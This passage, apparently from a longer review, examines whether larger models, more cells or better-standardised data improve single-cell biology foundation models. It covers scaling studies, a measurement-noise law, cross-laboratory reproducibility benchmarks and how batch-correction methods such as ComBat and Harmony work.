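Results for model size are more favourable to scaling. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, assembled about 104 million human cells and trained new Geneformer models with 38 million to 316 million parameters. The loss on held-out cells fell as a power law in the number of parameters, as the middle term of the formula describes. Larger models also learned more from each example. Each model in these scaling runs processed only a tenth of the collection, so the runs show how fast models of different sizes learn early in training but give much less evidence about the loss they would eventually reach.

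The same researchers trained two models further and tested them on four questions about genes, such as which genes the protein NOTCH1 controls. The 316-million-parameter model did better on all four than methods trained specifically for each task, without any training on the tasks itself. The 104-million-parameter model also did so, but only after a little training on each task.

This is good evidence that increasing model size helps, but not that increasing compute does. The smaller model went through the collection three times and the larger one only once, so by the 6 × N × D rule they took almost the same amount of compute to train. The larger model did better because its developers used that compute for more parameters and fewer passes through the data.

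Chevalier, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *TEDDY*, trained a family of models on 116 million human and mouse cells. Their abstract reports that performance "improved predictably with both data volume and parameter count". The details are less encouraging. They fitted

loss = 14.95/N^0.10

which means that a model ten times as large would have a loss about a fifth lower. But the step from 160 million to 400 million parameters brought only a modest improvement and fell off the power law. Each model also went through the data only once, so processing more cells always meant more compute, and the gains from data volume are gains from both.

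TEDDY's performance on a medical task did rise with size. The task was to identify 13 diseases in cells from 82 donors who were absent from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, the largest model got 72% right, compared with 64% for Nicheformer, the best of the competing models. On five diseases absent from TEDDY's training data, its lead over Nicheformer was too small to distinguish from noise. Nicheformer was trained on a similar number of cells, 110 million, and both did better than most models trained on fewer. Chevalier and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the number of cells matters for new diseases, but the competing models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of cell number from that of design. Part of TEDDY's advantage came from metadata. Training a 70-million-parameter version to predict each cell's disease, tissue, type and sex as well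 as its genes improved its scores on the new donors without adding any cells.

Kendiukhov varied model size over a much wider range, from 533 parameters to 101 million, on 200,000 cells, and found

loss = 1.444 + 2.153/N^0.266

The loss fell from 2.10 for the smallest model to 1.46 at 19 million parameters, then rose to 1.48 at 101 million. The 19-million-parameter model was within 0.02 of the fitted floor, so a larger one had little room to improve on these data. The largest model may also have been held back because every model used the same learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training. The best rate changes as models grow, so Sharipov and colleagues chose a new one for each size.

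The exponents in the three formulas, 0.81, 0.10 and 0.27, are not directly comparable as estimates of how much size helps. The studies measure loss in different ways, and Chevalier and colleagues' formula has no floor, meaning a minimum that the loss approaches as size grows. Fitting a formula without a floor makes a curve that is levelling off look like a slow decline that continues forever.

### Why the results differ

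Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the training loss with performance on tasks, and the two can even move in opposite directions. Sharipov and colleagues trained models on a broad collection of tissues and, during training, tracked the loss on untreated cells from a perturbation benchmark. That loss fell sharply over the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of the run and ended higher than it began, while the ordinary loss kept falling. This happened at every model size and amount of data. They suggest that the broad collection gradually pulled the model away from the few cell lines in the benchmark.

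Models built to predict perturbations show a milder version of the same problem. GEN's *virtual cells go multiscale to predict complex biology* presents X-Cell, from the company Xaira, as the first virtual cell to demonstrate a scaling law. Sharipov and colleagues report that X-Cell's training loss followed a power law up to 3.1 billion parameters. But its predictions of which genes respond to a perturbation stopped improving at around 1.6 billion, and its developers blame a lack of variety in the data. In *SCALE* (2026), increasing a perturbation model from 184 million to 280 million parameters did not improve its results on biological measures. *Evaluating the learnability of single-cell large language models on multiple tasks* also found that a larger model can do worse.

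Some tasks are also too easy to show scaling. Sharipov and colleagues asked a model with only 4.43 million parameters to generate new cells of a given type, then compared the average gene activity of these cells with that of real ones. The correlation was 0.960. Real cells put through the same compression scored 0.964, so even a perfect model could have added only 0.004. Yet the same model's loss was 3.09, well above the fitted floor of 2.90. Larger models would therefore show a plateau in the correlation even as their loss kept improving. Recognising common cell types is probably too easy as well, since a few marker genes are often enough.

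Sharipov and colleagues give a more contested explanation for the plateaus in other studies, arguing that the models were too small to make use of more data. Their formula supports this only in part. In the table above, the small model's loss can never fall below 3.13, so it levels off at a higher loss than the large model's. But going from 38.1 million to 362 million cells lowers the loss by 0.15 in every row, because in the formula the benefit of extra data does not depend on model size. Larger models could still make better use of extra data in reality, but the formula leaves out the interaction between size and data that this would require.

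A little direct evidence comes from Chen, Schmidt and Henao, who also enlarged their models while keeping the 30 million training cells fixed. Performance improved mainly among the smallest models, so model size stopped limiting performance fairly soon as the models grew.

A difference in what the studies count as data explains more of the disagreement. Sharipov and colleagues increased the number of cells processed during training, while DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues changed the number of distinct cells available. The results can both be right, because a model may benefit from many more training steps but need only a small part of the collection for them.

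It may need so little because the cells in public collections are highly redundant. When Chevalier and colleagues downloaded CELLxGENE, it contained 160 million cells from 24,000 donors, an average of nearly 7,000 per donor. Cells from one donor share that person's genes and medical history, and usually a laboratory's batch effects, so a donor's last thousand cells add much less than the first thousand. Only 70 million of the 160 million cells came from primary datasets, so the TEDDY training set of 116 million must include at least 46 million from secondary datasets, which often reuse cells published elsewhere. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues removed duplicate studies from their collection and warn that anyone who skips this step will greatly overestimate the number of unique cells.

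They also compared two training sets of equal size, one from their 2021 collection and one from the new, more varied collection. The new data gave a lower loss. This may be because the data were more varied or because newer instruments detect more genes per cell, since the experiment changed both. The position paper *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* (Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main shortage is in the range of biological conditions covered. According to Sharipov and colleagues, its main experiment kept the number of cells equal, and models predicted a perturbation better when their training data included it in more kinds of cell.

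### Cell images

There is less evidence from microscope images, and it leaves more room for scaling to help. *CHAMMI-75* (2025) trained models on increasingly large portions of a collection that combines dozens of microscopy datasets, and tested them on a separate benchmark where 100 is a perfect score.

| Training data | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 datasets | 100,000 | 41.0 |
| 10 datasets | 150,000 | 53.4 |
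| 74 datasets | 560,000 | 54.9 |
| Largest version | More than 560,000 | 59.2 |

The score was still rising at the end, so there is no sign of the plateau found with RNA data. But the number of images does not explain the pattern well. The first step increased the number of images by only half and raised the score by 12.4 points, while the second nearly quadrupled the number of images and raised the score by 1.5 points. The first step also more than tripled the number of datasets, which suggests that variety mattered more than the number of images. Alternatively, one of the seven added datasets may have resembled the benchmark. Training time also rose with the number of images, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would have come from training longer on fewer images.

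### What a plateau can mean

If a model's performance plateaus as the number of training cells increases, that is evidence against collecting more of the same data. It does not show that better data would help, because a plateau can have several causes.

If the score is already about as high as the task allows, as with the correlation of 0.960, no kind of data can raise it much, and researchers need a harder test. If the cells are redundant, samples from new tissues, diseases and donors should help, but these need not be standardised or paired. If the model's design is the limit, a change like the one in GF_CAB can improve results without new data.

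Noise is the cause that best supports the claim. Kendiukhov points out that the floor in a scaling law combines technical noise with the randomness of cells. Better laboratory protocols could lower the technical part, but the biological part is fixed for a given set of measurements. A fit to one collection gives only the total, so a funder cannot use it to work out how far cleaner data would lower the floor.

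A fair comparison of standardised and mixed cells has to keep the number of cells and the compute equal, change only the quality of the training data, and test both models on the same new samples. If each model is tested on its own kind of data, the one with the lower loss may not be the better one. A model can reduce its loss on mixed cells by recognising which laboratory they came from. Standardised cells offer less of this help, so a model trained and tested on them could have a higher loss and still have learned more biology.

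## Experiments that change the quality and content of the training data

Researchers can test how data quality affects a model by adding noise to an existing dataset, which is much easier than removing it. For example, randomly deleting half of the RNA molecules detected in a sequencing run produces data close to what a less sensitive instrument would have recorded from the same cells. The cells and the training program stay the same, so any change in performance comes from the quality of the data. In *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025) did this with RNA counts and added noise to images and protein sequences in similar ways, fitting 1,670 models in all.

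### Scoring models when the data change

The training loss cannot serve as the score here, because noisy counts are harder to predict however much a model has learned. Gowri and colleagues instead held back one piece of information about each cell, which they call an auxiliary signal, and afterwards estimated how much the cell's embedding revealed about it. The score is the mutual information between the embedding and this hidden signal. A score of 2 bits is worth as much as knowing which of four equally likely groups a cell belongs to. They used four RNA datasets, each with its own hidden signal:

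- the age of the embryo, for about 10 million mouse cells
- the levels of surface proteins, for about 100,000 human blood cells
- the RNA profile of a cell with the same ancestor, for about 100,000 mouse blood-forming cells
- the RNA profile of a neighbouring cell, for about 68,000 cells in a slice of mouse brain

The study compared four ways of making embeddings. Random projection combines the genes with random weights and learns nothing from the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of genes that vary most between cells. scVI is a neural network that compresses a cell's counts into 16 numbers and reconstructs the counts from them, with an explicit allowance for noise. The fourth method was a small version of Geneformer.

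Before adding noise, they varied the number of training cells, N, and found that the scores of the trained models followed

score = I∞ − (N/Nsat)^(−s)

I∞ is the score with unlimited cells, and s sets how quickly the model approaches it. Nsat is the number of cells at which the score comes within 1 bit of I∞. Nsat was below 10,000 for most models and tasks, so Gowri and colleagues conclude that more cells would add little. This fits the early plateaus that DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues found. But 1 bit is a large shortfall. If Nsat were 10,000 and s were 0.3, a model trained on 100,000 cells would still score half a bit below I∞.

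### The noise law

When Gowri and colleagues deleted molecules, every model got worse on every dataset. The scores followed

I(η) = Imax − ½ log₂[(η/η̄ + 1)/(η/η̄ + 2^(−2·Imax))]

I(η) is the model's score when the data have signal-to-noise ratio η. Imax is the score it would reach with noiseless measurements of the same number of cells. η̄ is the signal-to-noise ratio at which the model comes within half a bit of Imax, so a model with a low η̄ tolerates noise well.

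For RNA, η is proportional to the UMI count. If an instrument detects λ molecules on average, the count varies by chance, with a variance of about λ. The squared signal divided by the noise variance is then about λ²/λ = λ. This is why η̄ can be given in UMIs per cell.

The law comes from the theory of noisy communication channels. In the simplest version, the hidden signal is a single number Y with variance σY². The cell's true state is X = Y + U, where U has variance σU² and stands for everything about the cell that is unrelated to the hidden signal. The instrument records

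Z = √η · X + error

where the error has a variance of 1. All the quantities follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The measurement then has a total variance of η(σY² + σU²) + 1, of which ησU² + 1 has nothing to do with Y. For Gaussian quantities, the mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

I(Y; Z) = ½ log₂[(η(σY² + σU²) + 1)/(ησU² + 1)]

As η grows, the 1s become negligible and the information approaches Imax = ½ log₂[(σY² + σU²)/σU²]. Substituting this and η̄ = 1/σU² gives the law.

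Suppose σY² is 15 and σU² is 1, so Imax is 2 bits. The model scores about 0.62 bits at η = 0.1η̄, 1.54 bits at η̄ and 1.94 bits at 10η̄. The first tenfold increase in detected molecules adds 0.9 bits and the second only 0.4.

The law explained about 98% of the variation in 193 curves from RNA, image and protein models. The high figure is less impressive because each curve has two adjustable numbers and is based on about nine models on average. The derivation is exact only for a single Gaussian variable, and Gowri and colleagues say they do not know why the law fits data on thousands of genes so well.

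The curves also include the effect of noise in the test cells. Random projection learns nothing from training cells, yet its scores fell too, so the test cells must also have lost molecules. A funder who pays for a cleaner training set helps the model learn more, but the model will still have less information to work with when given a noisy cell, unless the hospitals and laboratories that use it also improve their own measurements.

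### Which tasks need more sensitive measurements

Gowri and colleagues used the law to estimate how many UMIs per cell a model would need to reach 90% of its Imax. The table compares these estimates with the actual counts.

| Hidden signal | UMIs per cell in the data | Needed by scVI | Needed by Geneformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the embryo | 2,500 | 2,800 | 2,600 |
| Cell with the same ancestor | 2,580 | 5,100 | 4,200 |
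| Neighbouring cell | 367 | 5,000 | 2,200 |
| Surface proteins | 8,100 | 45,000 | 8,100 |

The existing data are nearly good enough for scVI to tell an embryo's age. Low measurement sensitivity limits its performance on the other three signals. To reach 90% of its limit, scVI would need twice as many molecules for related cells, over five times as many for surface proteins and nearly fourteen times as many for neighbouring cells. These figures are extrapolations, because Gowri and colleagues could only remove molecules from the data, not add them.

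They write that Geneformer was already near its limit on every dataset, but their own estimates support this only for age and surface proteins. That limit, Imax, was 0.4 to 1.4 bits lower for Geneformer than for scVI on all four tasks, and scVI also did better at the noise level of the actual data. Someone using this Geneformer model to predict surface proteins would gain little from deeper sequencing and could do better by switching to scVI.

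Images and protein sequences tolerated much more noise relative to the quality of ordinary data. A model that identified eight types of kidney cell kept 90% of its maximum score when the researchers reduced the images from 224 × 224 pixels to the equivalent of about 15 × 15, although one type, podocytes, needed sharper images. The researchers also replaced amino acids at random in 63,000 sequences of the coronavirus spike protein and tested whether embeddings from the protein language model ESM2 still indicated when each sample was collected. The score held steady until about one amino acid in 1,000 was wrong, an error rate well above that of modern sequencing. By contrast, many single-cell methods detect far fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules.

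A laboratory with a fixed sequencing budget can measure many cells shallowly or fewer cells deeply. In the example with an Imax of 2 bits, suppose that Nsat is 5,000 and s is 0.5. Cutting the number of cells from 100,000 to 10,000 would lose about 0.5 bits. Detecting ten times as many molecules in each remaining cell would gain 0.9 bits if the laboratory started at 0.1η̄, but only 0.4 bits if it started at η̄. Measuring fewer cells more deeply would therefore be the better choice only in the first case.

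That calculation adds the two effects together, which may be wrong because Gowri and colleagues studied cell number and noise separately. They also left out model size and compute. Their Geneformer had at most 13.5 million parameters, so the experiments do not show whether a model with hundreds of millions would need fewer molecules. The law therefore shows that better measurements help, but not whether they help more than spending the same money on compute.

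### Flaws that more sequencing cannot fix

Deleting molecules at random imitates only one kind of flaw, because it increases the noise in each cell without changing batch shifts. Each of the four RNA datasets also came from a single study, so the experiment included little variation between laboratories.

In the derivation of the noise law, a batch shift would belong in U, because it is unrelated to the hidden signal and does not shrink as the instrument becomes more sensitive. If the shift had a variance of 1, σU² in the example would rise from 1 to 2, and Imax would fall from 2 bits to 1.54. More sequencing would not recover the lost half bit. A model could recover it by identifying each cell's laboratory and subtracting the shift, unless the laboratory and the hidden signal were confounded. Anyone who fitted the noise law to data from many laboratories would see only a low Imax, and might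 blame the model.

Differences in protocol often cause both noise and batch effects. If one laboratory detects half as many molecules as another, its data are noisier and also have a batch effect. If slow preservation destroys some RNAs faster than others, the loss is systematic. Sun, Eroglu and Hausser write that biologists still lack a quantitative understanding of which experimental factors cause batch effects and how each one biases the count for each gene. They suggest processing biologically identical samples while varying the kit version, the technician and the speed of the work. Without such measurements, researchers cannot add realistic batch effects to a dataset as easily as Gowri and colleagues added noise.

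Some flaws are common to nearly all laboratories, and a shared protocol would preserve them. Most large single-cell datasets come from methods that capture RNA by its poly(A) tail, a string of repeated letters at one end of the molecule, so they miss many RNAs that have no tail. Newer methods capture more of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection* that it is still unknown whether the extra RNAs improve predictions, and that finding out will take comparisons that control for sequencing depth, cost and model design.

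### Reprocessing public data with the same software

Researchers can remove some differences between laboratories' data without repeating any experiments. A sequencer produces short sequences called reads, which software matches to genes and counts. Laboratories use different programs, versions of the reference genome and counting rules. For example, the RNA in a cell's nucleus often still contains introns, stretches that the cell later cuts out. If one program counts reads from introns and another discards them, the same sample will give different counts.

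The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, avoids this problem in its scBaseCount collection by taking the raw reads from public studies made with 10x Genomics technology and processing them all in the same way. *scBaseCamp*, which introduced the collection under its original name, describes more than 230 million cells from 21 organisms. It found that uniform processing reduced the artefacts caused by inconsistent software choices in studies that included both whole cells and isolated nuclei. The collection has since grown to more than 502 million cells, according to *Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics* (2026).

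The result is still not standardised data in the strict sense, because the tissue went through the protocols of hundreds of different studies.

There is little evidence on how much reprocessing helps trained models. Arc Institute's *Stack* describes a model pretrained on 149 million cells from scBaseCount that predicted perturbations better than other models. But the model also has a new design that lets it compare cells with one another, and its developers trained it further on 55 million cells from other collections, so its results cannot show how much the uniform processing contributed. Sharipov and colleagues used scBaseCount for all their scaling runs, so they had no differently processed data to compare it with.

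A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same cells, once with the counts the original laboratories published and once with the counts from scBaseCount. This would need compute but no new samples.

### Which cells the data contain

The choice of cells can matter as much as the quality of the measurements. In *Consequences of training data composition for deep learning models in single-cell biology*, Nadig, Thoutam and colleagues (2025) trained each model on 101,879 cells and changed only where the cells came from. They scored each model on how well it compressed and reconstructed the RNA profiles of new cells, with 1 as a perfect score. Most experiments used a model related to scVI but with a simpler decoder, the part that reconstructs the counts.

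A model trained on healthy blood scored 0.69 on new blood cells, 0.38 on bone marrow, 0.24 on a skin cancer and 0 on neurons. A model trained on the same number of bone marrow cells scored 0.62 on bone marrow. To check that missing cell types were responsible, Nadig and colleagues trained more models on blood with either the B cells or the monocytes removed. Each model did worse on the cell type missing from its training data, mainly because it made large errors on a few genes that are important in those cells, such as CD74 in B cells.

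They then added a second set of 101,879 cells from another source to the healthy blood. As a control, they also doubled the amount of healthy blood. Three kinds of addition gave quite different results:

- **Cancer cells.** A varied collection of blood cancers did little to improve performance on cancers absent from training. When they repeated the experiment with healthy bone marrow as the base, leaving out one cancer study at a time, only one of four left-out studies showed a clear benefit, a gain of 17%. It was a study of multiple myeloma, a cancer that other studies in the training set also covered.
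- **Perturbed cells.** Cells from two blood cancer lines in which researchers had suppressed single genes did not help with unseen cell types. The score on bone marrow was 0.36 with them and 0.38 without.
- **Stem cells pushed towards many fates.** Researchers had made these by activating different transcription factors in embryonic stem cells. Adding them raised the score on neurons from 0 to 0.12, and no other training set got above 0.03.

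The cancer result may mean that tumour cells differ from one another in much the same ways as healthy cells do, such as how fast they divide. Most of what the models trained with cancer data learned could be calculated from the embeddings of a model trained only on healthy marrow. Nadig and colleagues also suspect that adding small cancer datasets from many sources to a large, systematic collection of healthy cells adds more batch effects than useful biological information. That would support the third part of the claim, that producing data uniformly helps, but they did not test it.

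The stem cells included no true neurons, but they had many more active genes than the other sources, including some that neurons use. They also came from a single dataset, so they covered a wide range of cell states with few technical differences. One experiment may therefore give a funder both variety and uniformity. However, a score of 0.12 is still poor, Geneformer showed no similar improvement, and the benefit shrank when the basic training set was a broad atlas that already contained brain cells. All these results are for reconstruction, and the pattern may differ for tasks such as predicting drug responses.

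Dibaeinia and colleagues describe the shortage of varied conditions in perturbation data as a problem of transport, a term from the study of cause and effect. A result transports if it still holds in a different setting. Suppose a drug stops one type of tumour cell from dividing by blocking a growth signal. Another type may have a second growth signal that takes over, so the drug does nothing. Data from a million more cells of the first type would not reveal this. They point out that simple methods already match elaborate models within one setting, while no current model predicts reliably across settings. They support the argument with an analysis of a leading model on 22 million immune cells.

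This is a reason not to collect more of the same data, but it isn't a reason to standardise data, since many laboratories with different protocols could also supply new settings. Dibaeinia and colleagues still want larger models and datasets, along with more varied data and models that learn causes. Reweighting existing data is an alternative to collecting more varied data, but it failed when Sharipov and colleagues tried it. They gave every cell type equal weight in training, which shifted the training too far towards rare types.

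### A small, selected dataset against a large atlas

The most direct comparison between well-chosen data and sheer quantity comes from the drug discovery company Recursion. In *Effective Biological Representation Learning by Masking Gene Expression*, Kenyon-Dean, Selega and colleagues (2026) trained the same model design, TxFM, separately on an atlas of 57 million cells and on 1.4 million samples from nine public datasets, which they chose for their relevance to cancer and perturbations. The model trained on the atlas also received four times as much compute.

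Researchers tested two versions of a model, one trained on a small collection of cells and the other on an atlas with forty times as many cells and four times the compute. The test used three cell lines absent from the training data, in which 2,392 genes had been suppressed one at a time. The score averages six measures, such as whether cells with the same perturbation get similar embeddings. Shuffled labels score 19.4. The version trained on the small collection scored 39.1 and the atlas version 35.6, so the extra cells and compute did not make up for the atlas's less relevant data.

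Much of the advantage came from the small collection's K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line measured with a protocol similar to that of the test data. Without them, the score fell to 36.7, which removes about two-thirds of the lead over the atlas. Adding back 72,000 unperturbed K562 cells raised it to 38.2. Since these cells contain no examples of perturbations, the model may have benefited from training on data from a similar protocol. If so, this is evidence that it helps to train a model on data made in the same way as the data it will be used on. But the K562 cells also added a cell line, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

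Another result supports mixing methods. The small collection included about 33,000 bulk RNA samples (about 2% of the total), which measure whole pieces of tissue instead of single cells. Removing them lowered the score on one of the six measures, the consistency of embeddings for the same perturbation, from 37.3 to 34.6. Removing all 450,000 perturbed K562 cells lowered it to 34.3. Bulk samples come from very different protocols, so a rule that admitted only uniform single-cell data would have excluded samples that improved this score.

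Kenyon-Dean and colleagues also tested whether compute could replace selection. For the main version of the dataset, they had dropped about three-quarters of the K562 cells, keeping mostly those whose perturbation had clearly changed their RNA. When they included all the K562 cells and used the same compute, consistency fell from 37.3 to 35.6. Doubling the compute raised it to 36.7, recovering most of the loss. On a separate test of how many known gene relationships the model had learned, the full set did slightly better than the selected one, at 44.9% against 43.9%. Enlarging the model from 159 million to 403 million parameters on the selected data lowered the training loss but improved neither result.

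## Comparisons of the same sample across laboratories, and tests of correction software

When data from two hospitals differ, the cause may be their methods or their patients. Sending both hospitals the same material rules out the patients as the cause. Such comparisons bear on the third part of the claim, that uniform production helps. Uniform production is most valuable if laboratories get very different results from the same material and software cannot correct the differences.

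### RNA and proteins from one family

The Quartet Project, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, produces samples for comparing measurements across laboratories. *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project grew B cells from a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. It extracted DNA, RNA, proteins and metabolites (small molecules) from the same cultures and filled more than 1,000 vials with each material. Laboratories then measured each family member's samples three times.

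The project scores a laboratory by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the differences between family members with the differences between repeated measurements of one member. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 0 means that samples from two people look no more different than two measurements of the same sample.

Scores ranged from 8.7 to 31.0 for RNA and from 0.9 to 30.5 for proteins, so the worst protein data barely distinguished the parents from their daughters. The make of the instrument explained little of this variation. Data from two brands of RNA sequencer had average scores of 20.4 and 19.5, while scores varied widely between laboratories using the same brand. Giving every laboratory the same machine would therefore not have made their data equally good.

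Those scores are for data from one laboratory at a time. When Zheng and colleagues pooled the data from all laboratories, the score fell to about zero for every kind of measurement except DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active). For the other kinds, the pooled data could not be used to tell the family members apart, even though some laboratories could do so with their own data.

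The family is a hard test, however, because all four samples contain the same type of cell and the twins share their DNA. A neuron differs from a T cell much more than one person's B cells differ from another's, so the same batch effects would do less harm in a study of cell types.

### Thirteen protocols for single cells

Mereu, Lafzi and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Protocols for Cell Atlas Projects*, tested how well different protocols would work together in the Human Cell Atlas, an international project to map the body's cells. They mixed human blood cells with mouse colon cells and three cell lines, then froze it all in identical portions. Laboratories sequenced about 3,000 cells with each of 13 protocols. The team processed all the results with the same software and compared the protocols at equal numbers of reads per cell, so neither the software nor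 the sequencing depth could explain the differences.

Cells of the same type, such as B cells, still separated by protocol, mainly because some protocols detected more genes per cell. Results were more consistent across protocols for the genes that distinguish cell types. After Mereu and colleagues merged the datasets with correction software, the cells grouped by type, and even rare types such as dendritic cells could be distinguished. Some differences between protocols remained within each type.

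Mixed protocols may therefore be good enough for mapping cell types. They are a bigger problem for comparing a patient's B cells with a healthy person's, because that difference also lies within a cell type.

Data from the protocols that best distinguished cell types were not always the easiest to merge with data from other protocols. Merging also worked less well when Mereu and colleagues reduced the number of reads, although the cell types stayed distinct. They suggest that consortia could set a minimum sequencing depth, a much looser rule than requiring everyone to use one protocol.

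Most of the experiments removed damaged cells before sequencing, which seems to have removed many usable colon cells as well. When the researchers skipped this step with one protocol, the share of mouse cells rose. Adjusting gene counts cannot recover cells discarded before sequencing.

Since the study had one main dataset per protocol, it cannot separate the effect of a protocol from that of the laboratory using it.

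### Living cells and drug responses

Cells also change as laboratories grow them. HeLa, a cervical cancer line, is the best-known example. Researchers collected 14 HeLa stocks from 13 laboratories, then grew and measured them in the same way. The two main varieties differed in gene activity about as much as cancer lines from different tissues do. In one stock, three months of continuous growth changed the activity of 6.4% of the measured genes more than twofold. *High variability of genomic instability and gene expression profiling* (Frattini, Fabbri and colleagues, 2015) found that four HeLa batches switched on different pathways when short of oxygen.

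These differences are biological, so a uniform measurement protocol will not remove them. Correction software that treats each laboratory as a batch might, but it would remove real differences between cells. A better solution is to distribute cells from one stock and record how long each laboratory has grown them. HeLa is an extreme case. *Analysis of public RNA-sequencing data reveals biological consequences of genetic heterogeneity* found that two other lines, H9 and HCT116, were very stable across laboratories.

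Measuring how cells respond to drugs leaves more room for error. Five research centres funded by the US National Institutes of Health received identical portions of a breast cell line, the same stocks of eight drugs, the same growth-medium additives and a detailed protocol. *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019) reports that the centres' first estimates of potency, the dose needed to slow growth by a set amount, differed by up to 200-fold.

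One centre then looked for the causes. Results varied less between different stocks than between centres testing the same stock, although the researchers had expected genetic differences between stocks to matter. The method of counting cells mattered more. One centre had replaced counting under a microscope with a common chemical test for ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two methods differed by 0.03 in the maximum effect of the drug neratinib but by 0.61 for etoposide, probably because some drugs change a cell's size or metabolism without killing it. Image software at another centre had counted dead cells as living.

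Errors like these are hard to correct afterwards. The ATP test shifted the results by different amounts for different drugs, so subtracting the same amount from every result would not fix them. For example, a correction based on neratinib would leave almost the whole error for etoposide.

When the centres repeated the experiment, the error was within about 2.5-fold for 90% of potency estimates. Within the centre that had investigated the causes of variation, it was about 1.5-fold, even for a new technician with no experience of the test. Much of the remaining difference between centres came from one centre that still used the ATP test. Identical materials and a written protocol had not been enough to make the centres' results agree, partly because some centres lacked the equipment to follow the protocol exactly. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making results reproducible adds about 20%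 to the cost of a large study.

### Spatial platforms

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking of high-throughput subcellular spatial transcriptomics platforms across human tumors*, compared four commercial platforms on serial sections from three tumours (colon, liver and ovarian). They also measured each tumour with single-cell RNA sequencing as a reference.

CosMx 6K detected more RNA molecules in total than Xenium 5K, but its counts for individual genes agreed much less well with the single-cell data. The mismatch remained among the 2,522 genes that both platforms measure, and stricter quality filters barely reduced it. CosMx also recorded more signal from control probes that match no human gene. A buyer who compared only the number of molecules detected could have misjudged the platforms' accuracy.

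More RNA drifted beyond the tissue edge with a third platform, Stereo-seq, than with Visium HD. Drift can cause one cell's RNA to be counted as its neighbour's, and rescaling the counts will not correct this. But Stereo-seq used frozen tissue and Visium HD used formalin-fixed tissue, so the platform may not be the only cause of the difference.

One team ran this comparison, so it measures differences between platforms, not between laboratories. *Comparison of imaging-based single-cell resolution spatial transcriptomics profiling platforms* tested three platforms on tumours of the lung and its lining, and found that data quality also depended on the age of the stored tissue and the design of the probes.

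The Spatial Touchstone project is trying to set common standards for spatial transcriptomics. St. Jude's *Spatial Touchstone brings quality control to spatial transcriptomics* describes a dataset that covers six tissues, two platforms and several institutes. One aim is to establish how many RNA molecules a normal cell from each tissue should contain. AZoLifeSciences' *Spatial Touchstone Project Brings Standardization to Spatial Transcriptomics* (2025) reports that laboratories can check whether their own samples pass, and that the project offers protocols for every step from tissue preparation to data collection.

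Such standards may become outdated quickly. *From Molecular Visualization to Spatial Landscapes* states that manufacturers revise their gene panels, chemistry and software every few months. A data collection project lasting years may therefore struggle to keep its data uniform, even if it buys everything from one supplier.

### How the main corrections work

ComBat, one of the most widely used correction programs, adjusts one gene or image feature at a time. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, give its model as

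measured value = α + γ + δ × error

Here α is the feature's average across all batches, γ is the batch's shift, and δ is the batch's scale, which is larger if its values are more spread out. The program estimates all three and calculates

corrected value = (measured value − α − γ)/δ + α

Suppose a gene's activity averages 10 in laboratory A and 14 in laboratory B, with standard deviations of 2 and 4, and that A's spread is the standard. Then the overall average α is 12, the shift γ is −2 for A and +2 for B, and the scaling factor δ is 1 for A and 2 for B. Values of 12 from A and 18 from B both become 14, because each is one standard deviation above its laboratory's average. Estimates of γ and δ are unreliable when a batch has few samples, so ComBat pulls them towards the values typical of other features in that batch.

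ComBat gives all cells from a laboratory the same correction for a given gene, which causes errors if the laboratories have different mixes of cell types. The mutual nearest neighbours method avoids this by matching individual cells. It pairs a cell in batch A with a cell in batch B only if each is among the other's closest matches in the opposite batch. The difference between the two cells in a pair is an estimate of the batch effect, and the method corrects every cell by averaging the estimates from nearby pairs.

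A cell type that exists only in A should form few pairs, because its closest matches in B will have closer matches elsewhere in A. The method works well if the batch effect is smaller than the differences between cell types. If it is larger, the program may pair different cell types, such as B cells with T cells.

Harmony corrects groups of similar cells in four steps:

1. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each cell to a short list of numbers.
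2. It sorts the cells into overlapping clusters, with a penalty for clusters dominated by one batch.
3. Within each cluster, it measures how far each batch's average is from the cluster's average and shifts the batch's cells to close the gap. Cells that belong partly to several clusters get a weighted mix of the shifts.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the clusters settle.

The result is a corrected embedding for each cell. Harmony does not correct the gene counts themselves.

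scVI, the neural network that Gowri and colleagues used in their noise experiments, makes its correction during training. When it reconstructs a cell's counts from the embedding, it also uses a label that identifies the batch. If laboratory B detects half as many molecules of some gene, the network can learn this from the label, so the embedding need not contain it. Training also penalises embeddings that hold more information than necessary, which encourages the network to leave the laboratory out. But nothing guarantees that it will leave it out completely.

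Sphering is common in drug screens that photograph cells in plates with hundreds of small wells. Researchers leave some wells untreated as controls, and the program measures how the image features vary among them. It then calculates

corrected profile = Σ^(−1/2) × (profile − μ)

where μ is the average profile of the control wells and Σ is their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. After this step, the controls vary equally in every direction.

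For example, suppose the standard deviation among the controls is 4 for brightness and 0.5 for nucleus shape, and the two are unrelated. A drug that changes both by 2 units will have a corrected effect of 0.5 on brightness and 4 on shape. This correction makes sense if the variation among untreated wells is mostly technical, but it makes a drug whose real effect is on brightness harder to detect.

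### How correction deletes real biology

Sphering estimates unwanted variation from controls. The other four methods usually estimate it from the samples under study, which is risky when batch and condition coincide. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains this with six samples from group A and six from group B, measured in two batches.

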